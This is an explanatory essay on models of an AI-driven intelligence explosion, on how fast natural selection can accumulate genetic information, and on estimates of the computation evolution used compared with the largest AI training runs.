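If r is again 1.5 but the company replaces its automated researchers only every six months, with the pace constant in between, efficiency rises about 100-fold in two and a half years instead of more than 1,600-fold. At three years the pace passes ten times the original, while the continuous model has already gone to infinity. Growth is still very fast, and efficiency improves almost 500-fold in the following six months. But it never becomes infinite at any date, because only six generations fit into three years and each adds a finite amount.

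Ord proves a general version of this. A finite-time singularity requires infinitely many generations before some fixed date, with ability passing every finite level along the way. Generation times must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Halving them each time is fast enough, as in the earlier example of doublings that took a year, then six months, then three. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

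Even a small, fixed improvement per generation produces a singularity if the generations get shorter quickly enough. But if generation times have a minimum, no amount of improvement per generation can produce one.

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case in which each generation of computers takes less time to develop than the last. Computing speeds were doubling about every two years. He imagined AI taking over the research behind this, so that faster chips would also mean faster researchers. The first doubling would take two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and the whole infinite series would take four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the series would still end in finite time if speed grew only with the square of the number of generations, but not if it grew in simple proportion to that number.

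Ord regards Solomonoff's model as instructive but impractical. Chips have taken more and more labour and money to improve, and manufacturing a new generation takes time however fast the designers think. Software has shorter generations, but he thinks it highly unlikely that any generation time could get arbitrarily close to zero. His examples range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, to months for better ways to train a model, to seconds for an AI system rewriting the code that gives it its tools and instructions. The fastest improvements affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An AI could keep rewriting its tools, but the gains would probably run out if the model using them stayed the same.

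Growth can therefore be faster than exponential and never reach a singularity. Ord considers this the default. Suppose a measure of ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Under the equation economists usually use, rising growth rates like these imply a coming singularity. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would increase about 310-fold in a year and keep growing without ever becoming infinite.

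### Slowing down again

A minimum generation time also suggests how an intelligence explosion might unfold. In the sequence Ord finds plausible, AI progress starts as exponential growth at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth speeds up. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. It finally flattens as the systems approach whatever limit applies. A model of accelerating growth would fit the period when generations are getting shorter, but would fail afterwards.

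How far software can improve matters as much as whether progress accelerates. If r = 1.5 and software starts out tripling yearly, a thousandfold improvement takes 2.5 years instead of the 6.3 it would take at the ordinary pace, with about four of those 6.3 years' worth of progress coming in the last twelve months. Progress stops there if software has reached its limit, but if a millionfold improvement is possible, the table shows another 6.3 years' worth arriving in under three months, though a minimum generation time could lengthen that. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will reach physical and computational limits, but that it is uncertain how much progress is possible first.

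In a growth model, A can also accelerate without much changing in the world, if it measures the wrong thing. Ord gives the example of a system with unlimited computing power. It would solve many problems but might still do badly in fields where answers can't be scored automatically, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks where they can. He has a similar worry about the time horizon, a popular measure of the length of task that AI systems can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in the test, but could still be uncreative or slow to learn.

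Whether we measure ability or its logarithm matters less. If ability goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm, so a singularity appears on both scales. But growth can be faster than exponential on one scale and not on the other, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use faster-than-exponential growth as a warning sign.

### Following the loop round

Jones's equation with AI labour assumes that doubling efficiency exactly doubles research labour. Cunningham and colleagues split this step into separate links and describe each with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same.

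In their basic loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. They calculate the loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of these two effects. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%, the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. They then add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is 1 − β in Jones's model. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without any extra people or chips.

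This total is the growth exponent m, calculated a different way. With λ at 1 and β at two-thirds, the direct effect is 0.33 and the loop through AI labour contributes 1, so the total is 1.33, as before. But if a shortage of computing power for experiments halves the effect of capability on discovery, the loop contributes 0.5, the total falls to 0.83, and progress fades. Because the links multiply, one weak link can offset several strong ones. Elasticities can also change over time, so a total above 1 today doesn't guarantee acceleration next year.

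Cunningham and colleagues use the same method to explain how an acceleration could stay narrow. They separate the abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the first kind needs to feed back into research for progress to accelerate. AI might therefore improve quickly at optimising code, and at other work with answers that are easy to check, but much more slowly at jobs for which good data are scarce. Progress inside AI companies would look explosive, while hospitals and building firms might change little. The researchers acknowledge that this division is a simplification, and gains in narrow abilities could spill over into broader ones.

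Self-improvement could also speed up only temporarily. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that process ten times more efficient, training takes 55% as much computation, so the company can do 1.8 times as much training with the same computation. If it makes the process a million times more efficient, the company can do just under twice as much. The process that AI can't improve then uses almost all the computation, so further improvements to the other one make little difference. Progress also slows when an algorithm is already close to perfect. For example, a piece of code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

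Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are very likely, since AI will surely be better at some parts of the work than at others. Self-improvement as a whole need not fade, though, because AI could start improving the neglected process too, or bring about a new spurt elsewhere. In a later research note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cunningham and co-author Parker Whitfill list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They think nobody can yet rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

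### More researchers or better ones

Another weakness of the simple model is its assumption that enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If labour is a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students must do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is just as implausible that enough copies of a mediocre AI system could replace a brilliant one.

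His alternative divides AI research into many tasks, some done by AI and the rest by people. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

If AI becomes more efficient but can't do any new tasks, AI work becomes abundant on the tasks it can do, and the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. How severe this bottleneck is depends on how far extra work on some tasks can make up for less work on others. Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks. If no such substitution is possible, research output can rise at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. With the moderate degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, it can rise about 370-fold.

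If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them. Each task then gets less AI labour, and output soon stops rising. So capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough, and in the long run the slower one determines whether progress accelerates. Each has its own return to research, with a threshold of 1.

AI never does every task in this model, because the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks quickly. If Tadepalli is right, the speed of automation matters more than its completion, and an explosion could begin before AI has automated the last research task, which people sometimes argue is impossible. He assumes that each 1% of technical progress removes the same percentage of the remaining human tasks. If the last few tasks are unusually hard to automate, perhaps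 because they require judgement that is hard for AI to learn, this assumption fails and so does the result.

Tadepalli then estimated the two returns from recent trends. The return for capability, based on the growth of time horizons, was well above 1, and the return for efficiency was 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. He ran many simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range, and progress accelerated by itself in 49% of them. This near-even split mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model covers only the chips that run automated researchers, so a shortage of chips for training or experiments could prevent an acceleration even if both returns are above 1.

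### Adding hardware and money

Every calculation so far has kept the stock of chips fixed. But better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can work within a single company as well as across the economy, and that it is clearly already working on a small scale. AI can also help with chip research.

Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone can accelerate it together. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips speeds up research in its own field by 0.8% and in the other by 0.3%. If only one of them improves, its progress fades. But if both improve by 1%, research on each speeds up by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1%, and progress accelerates. With more sectors and unequal links between them, the combined strength is the dominant eigenvalue of a table of these responses, or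 elasticities, and progress still accelerates when that value is above 1.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) developed this approach for an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors was enough to produce a singularity within six years. They also found that tasks AI can't yet do don't change the outcome if automation advances fast enough.

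Such a small amount of outside automation has a strong effect in the model, so an explosion shouldn't be dismissed just because software alone falls short of the threshold. The six-year figure is less credible. Ord's work on generation times suggests that a singularity in a model with continuous feedback may disappear once each cycle takes time, and the cycles involving chips and money are among the slowest. A new chip factory's output has to earn money before it can fund the next factory. Hardware and investment could therefore keep an acceleration going after software has run out of easy gains, but they are less likely to make it sudden.

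## How natural selection searches, and how fast

In the growth models, progress accelerates because each AI system is a better researcher than the last. Natural selection has no researcher, and the argument that engineers could do far better depends on how poorly it searches. Biologists have been calculating upper limits on the speed of natural selection since the 1950s, and their answers differ by a factor of thousands.

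### Selection as a procedure

*Cells as the first data scientists* equates Darwinian evolution with a search algorithm that repeats three steps: replication, variation and selection. The search needs copying errors to produce new variants and inheritance to carry gains from one generation to the next. In sexual species, replication also shuffles the genes of two parents, a process called recombination.

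The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher described the speed of this search in 1930. His "fundamental theorem" holds that selection raises a population's mean fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, where fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring. In symbols,

Δw̄ = V / w̄,

where w̄ is the mean fitness, Δw̄ is the change that selection makes to it in one generation, and V is the additive genetic variance. This is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from the separate effects of genes, so that children reliably inherit it.

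Suppose a share p of the population carries a gene variant that gives it 1% more offspring. If mean fitness is about 1, then V is p × (1 − p) × 0.01². When half the population has the variant, selection raises mean fitness by 0.0025% per generation. When one organism in a million has it, the gain is 250,000 times smaller, although the variant is just as useful. Selection is therefore slowest when an improvement is new and still rare. The theorem covers only the effect of selection. Harmful mutations keep arising and environments keep changing, so the fitness of a wild species may not rise at all.

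### The progress of one mutation

A new mutation starts in a single organism, and bad luck can wipe it out. In a stable population where offspring numbers vary at random, more than a third of organisms leave no surviving offspring. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in the 1920s that a mutation's chance of eventually spreading is about twice its advantage. A mutation with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance, so about fifty such mutations have to arise, on average, before one spreads.

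Even a lucky one takes a long time. In a population of a million, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at about one to a million, and each generation multiplies it by 1.01. To reach a million to one, the ratio has to grow by a factor of 10¹², which takes

ln(10¹²) / ln(1.01) ≈ 2,800 generations.

For a species with 25-year generations, this is about 70,000 years. Fewer than 1% of the population have the mutation for roughly the first third of that time. A 10% advantage would shorten the wait to about 290 generations. By contrast, a software company that finds a 1% improvement can put it into every copy of a program with the next update.

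For a new version of a gene to replace an old one, organisms with the old version have to die or fail to reproduce. In 1957 Haldane calculated how many. In the simplest case, the total number of these extra deaths is the size of the population times ln(1/p₀), where p₀ is the share that has the new version at the start. If p₀ is one in a million, the total is about 14 times the population. It doesn't depend on the size of the advantage, because a more useful gene causes the same number of deaths in fewer generations. The total roughly doubles in organisms that have two copies of each gene, and Haldane took 30 times the population as typical. If a species can withstand losing a tenth of each generation in this way, it can replace one gene every 300 generations.

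This calculation counts the deaths for each gene separately. But an animal that dies young may have inferior versions of twenty genes, in which case its death helps to replace all twenty. Much of the later disagreement about selection's speed is over how often this happens.

### Lenski's bacteria

The longest controlled test of selection began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli* into twelve flasks with a small, fixed supply of glucose. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each culture into fresh liquid. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes between six and seven generations. The researchers freeze a sample every 500 generations. Because the bacteria survive freezing, the team can thaw an ancestor, put it in a flask with its descendants and measure which grows faster.

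All twelve populations improved, and by generation 50,000 they grew roughly 70% faster than the ancestor in direct competition. Much of the gain came in the first few thousand generations, but in 2013 Lenski and two colleagues found that a curve with no upper limit fitted the measurements better than one that levels off. Even in a simple environment that hardly changes, selection was still producing improvements after 50,000 generations, although each one added less.

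The most striking change appeared in only one population, where some of the bacteria began to eat citrate after about 31,500 generations. Citrate had been in the liquid all along, but *E. coli* normally can't absorb it when oxygen is present. An accidental duplication had put a copy of the gene for a citrate transporter next to a genetic switch that is active in oxygen. Zachary Blount, a member of Lenski's group, then restarted the population from frozen samples of different ages. Citrate use evolved again only in restarts from the later samples, which suggests that the population had first picked up other mutations that made it possible.

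Those earlier mutations can't have directly helped the bacteria by letting them use citrate, since they couldn't use it yet. A designer who wanted citrate-eating bacteria could have aimed for the whole combination of mutations. In 2016 a group at the University of Idaho did something close to this by keeping *E. coli* for long periods with citrate and little else to eat, and obtained citrate users in as few as 12 generations. The search still worked by mutation and selection, but the experimenters sped it up by choosing conditions in which partial success was an advantage.

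### How many bits a generation?

The number of generations per gene is a poor measure of how much design selection can produce, because some genes matter far more than others. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, proposed a common measure, genetic information, which he defined as the negative logarithm of the probability that an organism would arise by chance. In base 2, the unit is the bit, so a result with a one-in-eight chance carries 3 bits.

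Kimura found that a population gains genetic information in proportion to the deaths from selection that Haldane had identified. If a gene version starts at a frequency of one in a million and spreads to the whole population, the population gains log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, and the deaths required total 14 times the population's size. Assuming a typical level of such deaths, Kimura estimated that the ancestors of today's higher animals had gained about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. That is an average of one bit every five years.

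A simple counting argument gives a similar speed. If a pair of animals has four offspring and the population stays constant, two survive. Keeping the fitter half provides one bit of information because it rules out half the candidates. The physicist Robert Worden published a general version of this argument in 1995 and defended it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). He argues that if each pair has n offspring, a species can gain at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation over the long run, whether or not it reproduces sexually. Sixteen offspring per pair would allow 3 bits. He measures information in the organism's traits, not its DNA, so a population that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed gains one bit. The limit applies to all of a species' traits combined.

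David MacKay, also a physicist, reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. He found a gain of roughly one bit per generation with mutation alone, in line with the older limit, and on the order of the square root of G bits with recombination.

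If each genome in a population has 10,000 positions, each set at random to good or bad with equal probability, organisms have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half average about 5,040. If sex shuffles their genes among the offspring, the next generation also averages about 5,040 and still varies enough for selection to repeat the process. Without shuffling, the descendants of a few good genomes take over, the variation runs out, and further progress depends on new mutations. With 10⁸ positions per genome, the same selection would add thousands of good positions in one generation.

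Kimura's bits measure how unlikely a random genome is to do as well, so they differ from a count of good positions. The difference is large at first, because about a fifth of random genomes already have 5,040 or more good positions. But the improbability grows as selection continues. In MacKay's model, a large and well-shuffled population of these genomes has three-quarters of its positions right after about 85 generations. The chance of a random genome doing as well is about one in 2¹⁹⁰⁰, so selection has supplied more than 20 bits a generation on Kimura's definition too, and sex does break the one-bit limit within the model.

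Worden's main reply is that MacKay's model is "irrelevant to any actual life form", because the effects of real genes don't simply add up. A protein works only if its parts fold together correctly, and a chain of chemical reactions needs every enzyme in it. He argues that fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. This objection is strong for parts that are useless until everything fits, but weaker for other traits. Selection in the model depends only on how organisms rank, and multiplying many small effects can rank them just as adding does.

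Worden's example is a new organ that requires 40 bits of design, such as a fish's detector for electric fields. All 40 bits are too unlikely to appear together by chance, so he divides the organ into ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. A stage takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so ten stages take 1,300, which comes to 0.03 bits a generation. But he assumes that each stage can start only after the one before. If the parts were useful separately, recombination would let all ten spread at the same time, and the organ would take roughly a tenth as long. The limit therefore depends on how much of a design can improve at once.

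The most general result is the one Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved. They define information by comparing the outcomes of evolution under selection with the outcomes that chance alone would produce. In each generation,

information gained ≤ k × N × C,

where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies within the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction. The early limits amounted to C by itself, so this one is N times higher.

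Selection can approach the higher limit only when it acts weakly on each gene. At the opposite extreme, if only the carriers of one new mutation can reproduce, the mutation takes over in a single generation, but an enormous number of potential offspring are lost. Most of that loss only makes the mutation spread faster, which doesn't change the final result. Weak selection shifts the odds slightly over many generations and loses far fewer offspring for each bit of information gained. According to Hledík and colleagues, Kimura's and Worden's limits were so strict because both men left out chance fluctuations.

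For example, in a population of 10,000 with modest variation in fitness, their limit would allow 600 bits a generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changes in its direction would have undone earlier gains. The proof shows that one bit a generation is not a universal limit, but it doesn't show how fast any real species evolved.

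### Yudkowsky's comparison

In his essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Unlike selection, a programmer can plan a part whose use depends on another that doesn't exist yet. He concludes that intelligence is by far the faster search method.

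The conclusion about speed holds even under a looser limit. At 600 bits a generation, a species with 25-year generations would gain only 24 bits a year, the equivalent of three typed letters. But an afternoon of programming isn't a fair measure of human search, because the programmer relies on languages, tools and mathematics that took many people centuries to develop, and most programs need testing before they work. A better comparison is between the whole history of computing and the evolution of a complex organ. If computing took decades and the organ took tens of millions of years, design was still about a million times faster in calendar time.

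In the blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky also tried to calculate how much genetic information selection could have produced. He accepted the limit of about one bit a generation for mammals and added a limit on how much information a species can keep. Copying errors damage about one DNA base in 10⁸ each generation. By a rule known as "one mutation, one death", removing each harmful mutation requires one organism to die or fail to reproduce. He reasoned that if selection can remove only about one mutation per organism each generation, it can protect at most about 10⁸ bases. At 2 bits a base, everything that matters in the human genome would fit into 25 megabytes.

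Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check his argument, but the simulation didn't produce the result he expected. Wei Dai, a reader, rewrote the program in another language and found that the amount of information selection could protect scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. By that rule, the whole human genome of three billion bases could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and advised readers not to cite his calculation.

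The error resembles the weakness in Haldane's sum. Removing a mutation may take a death, but the same death can remove many others. If organisms have 10,000 harmful mutations on average, ordinary variation gives some of them a hundred more and others a hundred fewer. Removing the half with more mutations therefore lowers the average by dozens at once, and sex restores the variation for the next round of selection.

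Hledík and colleagues found a related effect when they simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 genes under weak selection. No gene was reliably in its better version. Each held less than a tenth of a bit of information, but together they held 88 bits. This took about a fiftieth as much selection per bit as their formula gives for strong selection.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised another problem in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. A gene can be duplicated by accident and the copy can then change slightly, so a few selected bits can produce a long stretch of working DNA. Yudkowsky agreed that the speed limit doesn't cap the number of useful bases, but he still defended a separate limit based on copying errors. Aaronson noted that if this second limit were right, either computers could surpass evolution more easily than one might think, or 25 megabytes would be enough for almost anything.

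The broader argument is only somewhat weaker without the calculation. Yudkowsky still thought that a rate of about one bit a generation matched the observed pace of evolution, and nobody has observed a species gaining thousands of bits in a generation. A small genome also wouldn't have shown that intelligence is easy to find, because there are 2 to the power of 200 million different 25-megabyte files, and the difficulty is finding one that builds a brain.

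### Testing in the real world

One advantage of selection that this comparison leaves out is the number of trials it runs at once. Each of Lenski's flasks holds several hundred million bacteria by the end of the day. Over the experiment, practically every possible single-letter change to the genome has arisen many times in every population. Hledík and colleagues' limit rises in proportion to population size, so a large population can partly make up for the blindness of the search. Nobody had to pay for these trials in nature, but engineers who copy the method on computers have to pay for every one.

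Selection also tests each design in the environment where it has to work, so designs that fail there don't last. An intelligent designer's plan can rest on a false assumption, so the designer has to get the same information from experiments. Kruel argues in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* that any efficient intelligence depends on slow feedback from its surroundings. In AI research, training runs provide this feedback in hours to months, whereas feedback from a human generation takes decades. Waiting for feedback therefore limits the designer's speed advantage over selection but leaves most of it intact.

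Learning is another way around the limits on genetic information. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that selection faces a basic limit on how fast it can transfer information from the environment to the genome, and that evolved mechanisms of learning can overcome it. A rat, for example, can learn its way around a maze within its own lifetime, without generations of selection. Krakauer adds that organisms can't become more complex than the environment that selects them. If something similar holds for AI, faster learning would help only as long as there was more to learn from the available data or experiments.

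Kruel's other objection is that intelligence and evolution both depend on luck for discoveries that nobody knows to look for, although he grants that intelligence can plan ahead, cross gaps that would stop evolution and copy other people's solutions. He gives altruism as an example of a solution that selection found even though it isn't obvious from any individual's point of view. He also observes that aircraft can't match the efficiency and manoeuvrability of birds and insects.

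No one disputes that selection can produce excellent designs, as these examples show, but they are weak evidence about its speed. Insect flight has been evolving for more than 300 million years, while engineers have worked on flight for little more than a century and already build machines that fly faster and higher than any animal. Kruel also asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017. His more general question is harder to dismiss, because if the largest advances in AI come from lucky discoveries, a more intelligent researcher may make them only slightly more often. Running many automated researchers in parallel would help, for the same reason that a large population helps selection.

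Any method that works by small improvements may be slow to solve some problems. Biologists picture fitness as a landscape in which higher ground means more offspring and a population climbs uphill. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) distinguishes easy landscapes, where a population reaches a local peak in a moderate number of steps, from hard ones, where even the nearest peak is too far to reach in a feasible time. The difficulty comes from epistasis, where the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. If brains evolved on hard landscapes, selection probably left many improvements unmade, and a designer could find some of them. But a designer limited to one small change at a time might be slow for the same reason.

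### Does selection have a target?

Natural selection is usually said to optimise fitness, but the traits that bring fitness keep changing. In England, soot from factories darkened the trees on which peppered moths rest, and dark moths became common because birds could no longer see them easily. When the air became cleaner, light moths took over again, so the population ended roughly where it began despite strong selection throughout.

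Organisms also change the conditions for one another. Bacteria that produce a poison and its antidote can kill their competitors and take over. Once every survivor is immune, making the poison wastes energy, so bacteria that have stopped making it grow faster. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears, and the poison works again. Selection can also lower the average fitness of a population. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and outcompete them, but once every bush has become a tree, they all grow wood with energy that could have gone into fruit.

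Reproductive success is always relative to current rivals and surroundings, so it doesn't give selection a fixed direction the way engineers give one to a training run by keeping the same measure of error for millions of steps. It is still reasonable to describe the moths as having reproductive success as a constant target while only the means changed, since their colours followed survival and not chance.

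For most of the past 500 million years, natural selection favoured whatever traits led to more offspring at the time, including stronger shells, faster growth and resistance to disease. For many lineages, a larger brain wasn't worth the food it required. This is one reason not to judge how hard intelligence is to find by how long evolution took to produce it. An engineer who wants intelligence can select for it at every step, which would be an advantage over natural selection even if the engineer were no better at searching.

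## How much computation evolution used, compared with machine learning

If engineers can search for intelligence better than natural selection did, human-level AI should take less computation than evolution used, so an estimate of evolution's total would give an upper limit. The published estimates differ by about twenty powers of ten, and even the lowest is trillions of times the computation used in any known training run.

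### Two versions of the argument

Moravec compared AI to flight. Long before people flew, birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things can fly, just as human brains show that matter can think. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that this reasoning can lead to two different arguments.

One argument is that evolution's success shows the problem isn't extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This argument needs a separate reason to trust the engineers' ingenuity. If that reason is strong enough, evolution adds nothing, because sufficiently clever engineers could solve even problems that a blind search can't.

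The other is that engineers could run an artificial version of evolution on a computer until it produced human-level intelligence. This requires much less ingenuity but an enormous amount of computation, which people can at least try to estimate.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count only nervous systems, because engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of living cells. In artificial evolution, testing each candidate usually takes the most computation, and here testing means running the candidate's brain. So the number of neurons alive at once matters more than the number of animals.

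The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, together they would have 10²⁴ neurons. 100,000 is a generous figure, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom multiply the total by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

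The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations for each second of the neuron's life, and a model with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. More detailed models multiply that by up to 10,000, while models that lump neurons together might need only one operation per neuron. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life. The required speed is therefore

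10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × operations per neuron per second.

At 10¹⁰ operations per neuron, this comes to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, the upper end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. They give the lower end as 10³¹, but one operation per neuron gives 10³⁴, so their figure appears to be a thousand times too low. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected range for the year-long run is 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

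The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations a second, and Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of progress in chips would not provide enough computation to match evolution's. Engineers could save computation by selecting for intelligence alone, skipping mutations that have always been lethal, and setting tests that gradually get harder. But Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for estimating the savings, which could be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. They doubted that the savings would be large enough and relied instead on the looser argument from the difficulty of the problem.

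Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence*. In an online discussion of the book, *Superintelligence reading group 3*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano interpreted its estimate for rerunning evolution as 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a year. He thought a successful rerun might be worth $500 billion, enough to rent about 10²⁰ operations a second for a year. That left a gap of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude, which he expected 35 years of hardware improvements to reduce by only about five.

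### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines made the idea widely known. She used six "biological anchors", which are quantities from biology that might indicate how much computation it takes to train an AI system able to transform the economy. The evolution anchor is the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review from 2023, set out her calculation:

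10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations a second each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The typical animal in this sum is a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous. Cotra estimates that all the worms together perform 10²⁵ operations a second. This matches the total for Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons under the simplest model of a neuron, which counts one operation a second for each. If that model is too simple, Cotra's figure is much too low. She treated the anchor as a cautious upper estimate and gave it a weight of only 10%.

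Several critics thought Cotra's estimate of about 10⁴¹ FLOP was too low, because a computer would have to simulate the animals' environment as well as the animals. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, argued that leaving out the environment could make the estimate wrong by many powers of ten. He suggested the computer game Minecraft and current simulations of the atmosphere as possible ways to gauge the missing computation. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running either for a billion years would add at most about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible beside 10⁴¹.

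That calculation seems too favorable to the anchor, since it counts only one copy of a game that couldn't hold 10²¹ worms. If every worm needed its own Minecraft, at 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Simulating the environment could therefore take a trivial or an overwhelming amount of computation, depending on how detailed the world has to be and how many animals can share it. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the simulated creatures might play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom had also thought an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. This is plausible, but nobody has shown which simple environments, if any, would produce general intelligence.

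At the other extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose proposed simulating evolution molecule by molecule. At one operation per atom per second, this would take about 10⁶⁰ FLOP. As Ahuja and Schmidt note, this rate is almost certainly too low, but many of the atoms also had nothing to do with intelligence.

Ege Erdil based his estimate on energy instead. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit, so the energy the Earth receives from the Sun limits how much computation could have happened here. He adjusted for the inefficiency of real systems and the energy that evolution didn't use, and arrived at 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the rates at which a human body and a human brain turn energy into computation, and got upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰. These are close to Cotra's figure, which is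 mildly reassuring about the amount of computation in nature. But simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's energy budget doesn't limit how much computation it would take to rerun evolution on computers.

### The gap

The largest training run with a published estimate of its computation is that of xAI's Grok 4. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question for forecasters, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, put it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, still listed it as the largest known run in July 2026. Companies often keep these figures secret, so a larger run may well have taken place.

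Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. Epoch AI finds that the computation behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the gap would close in about 20 years, or between 18 and 24 years over Epoch AI's range of four- to sixfold growth. The other estimates take longer:

| Estimate of evolution's computation | FLOP | Years from Grok 4 at fivefold growth |
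|---|---|---|
| Energy, at a human body's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 19 |
| Animal brains (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 20 |
| Neurons, simplest model (Shulman and Bostrom, corrected) | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 21 |
| Energy, from Landauer's limit (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ | 26 |
| Neurons, most detailed model (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 35 |
| Every atom (Meandering Moose) | 10⁶⁰ | 48 |

The dates are close together only because fivefold growth is so fast, and it can't continue for nearly that long. Shulman and Bostrom reported that ordinary computers became ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, chips would be roughly a thousand times better after twenty years, and the remaining factor of about 2 × 10¹¹ would have to come mostly from using more of them. Even if a run cost only $1 million today, the larger run would cost more than a thousand times the world's annual output. The growth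 may slow much sooner. Epoch AI attributes about a third of it since 2018 to longer training runs and expects that this contribution could end after 2027, though companies could compensate with more chips.

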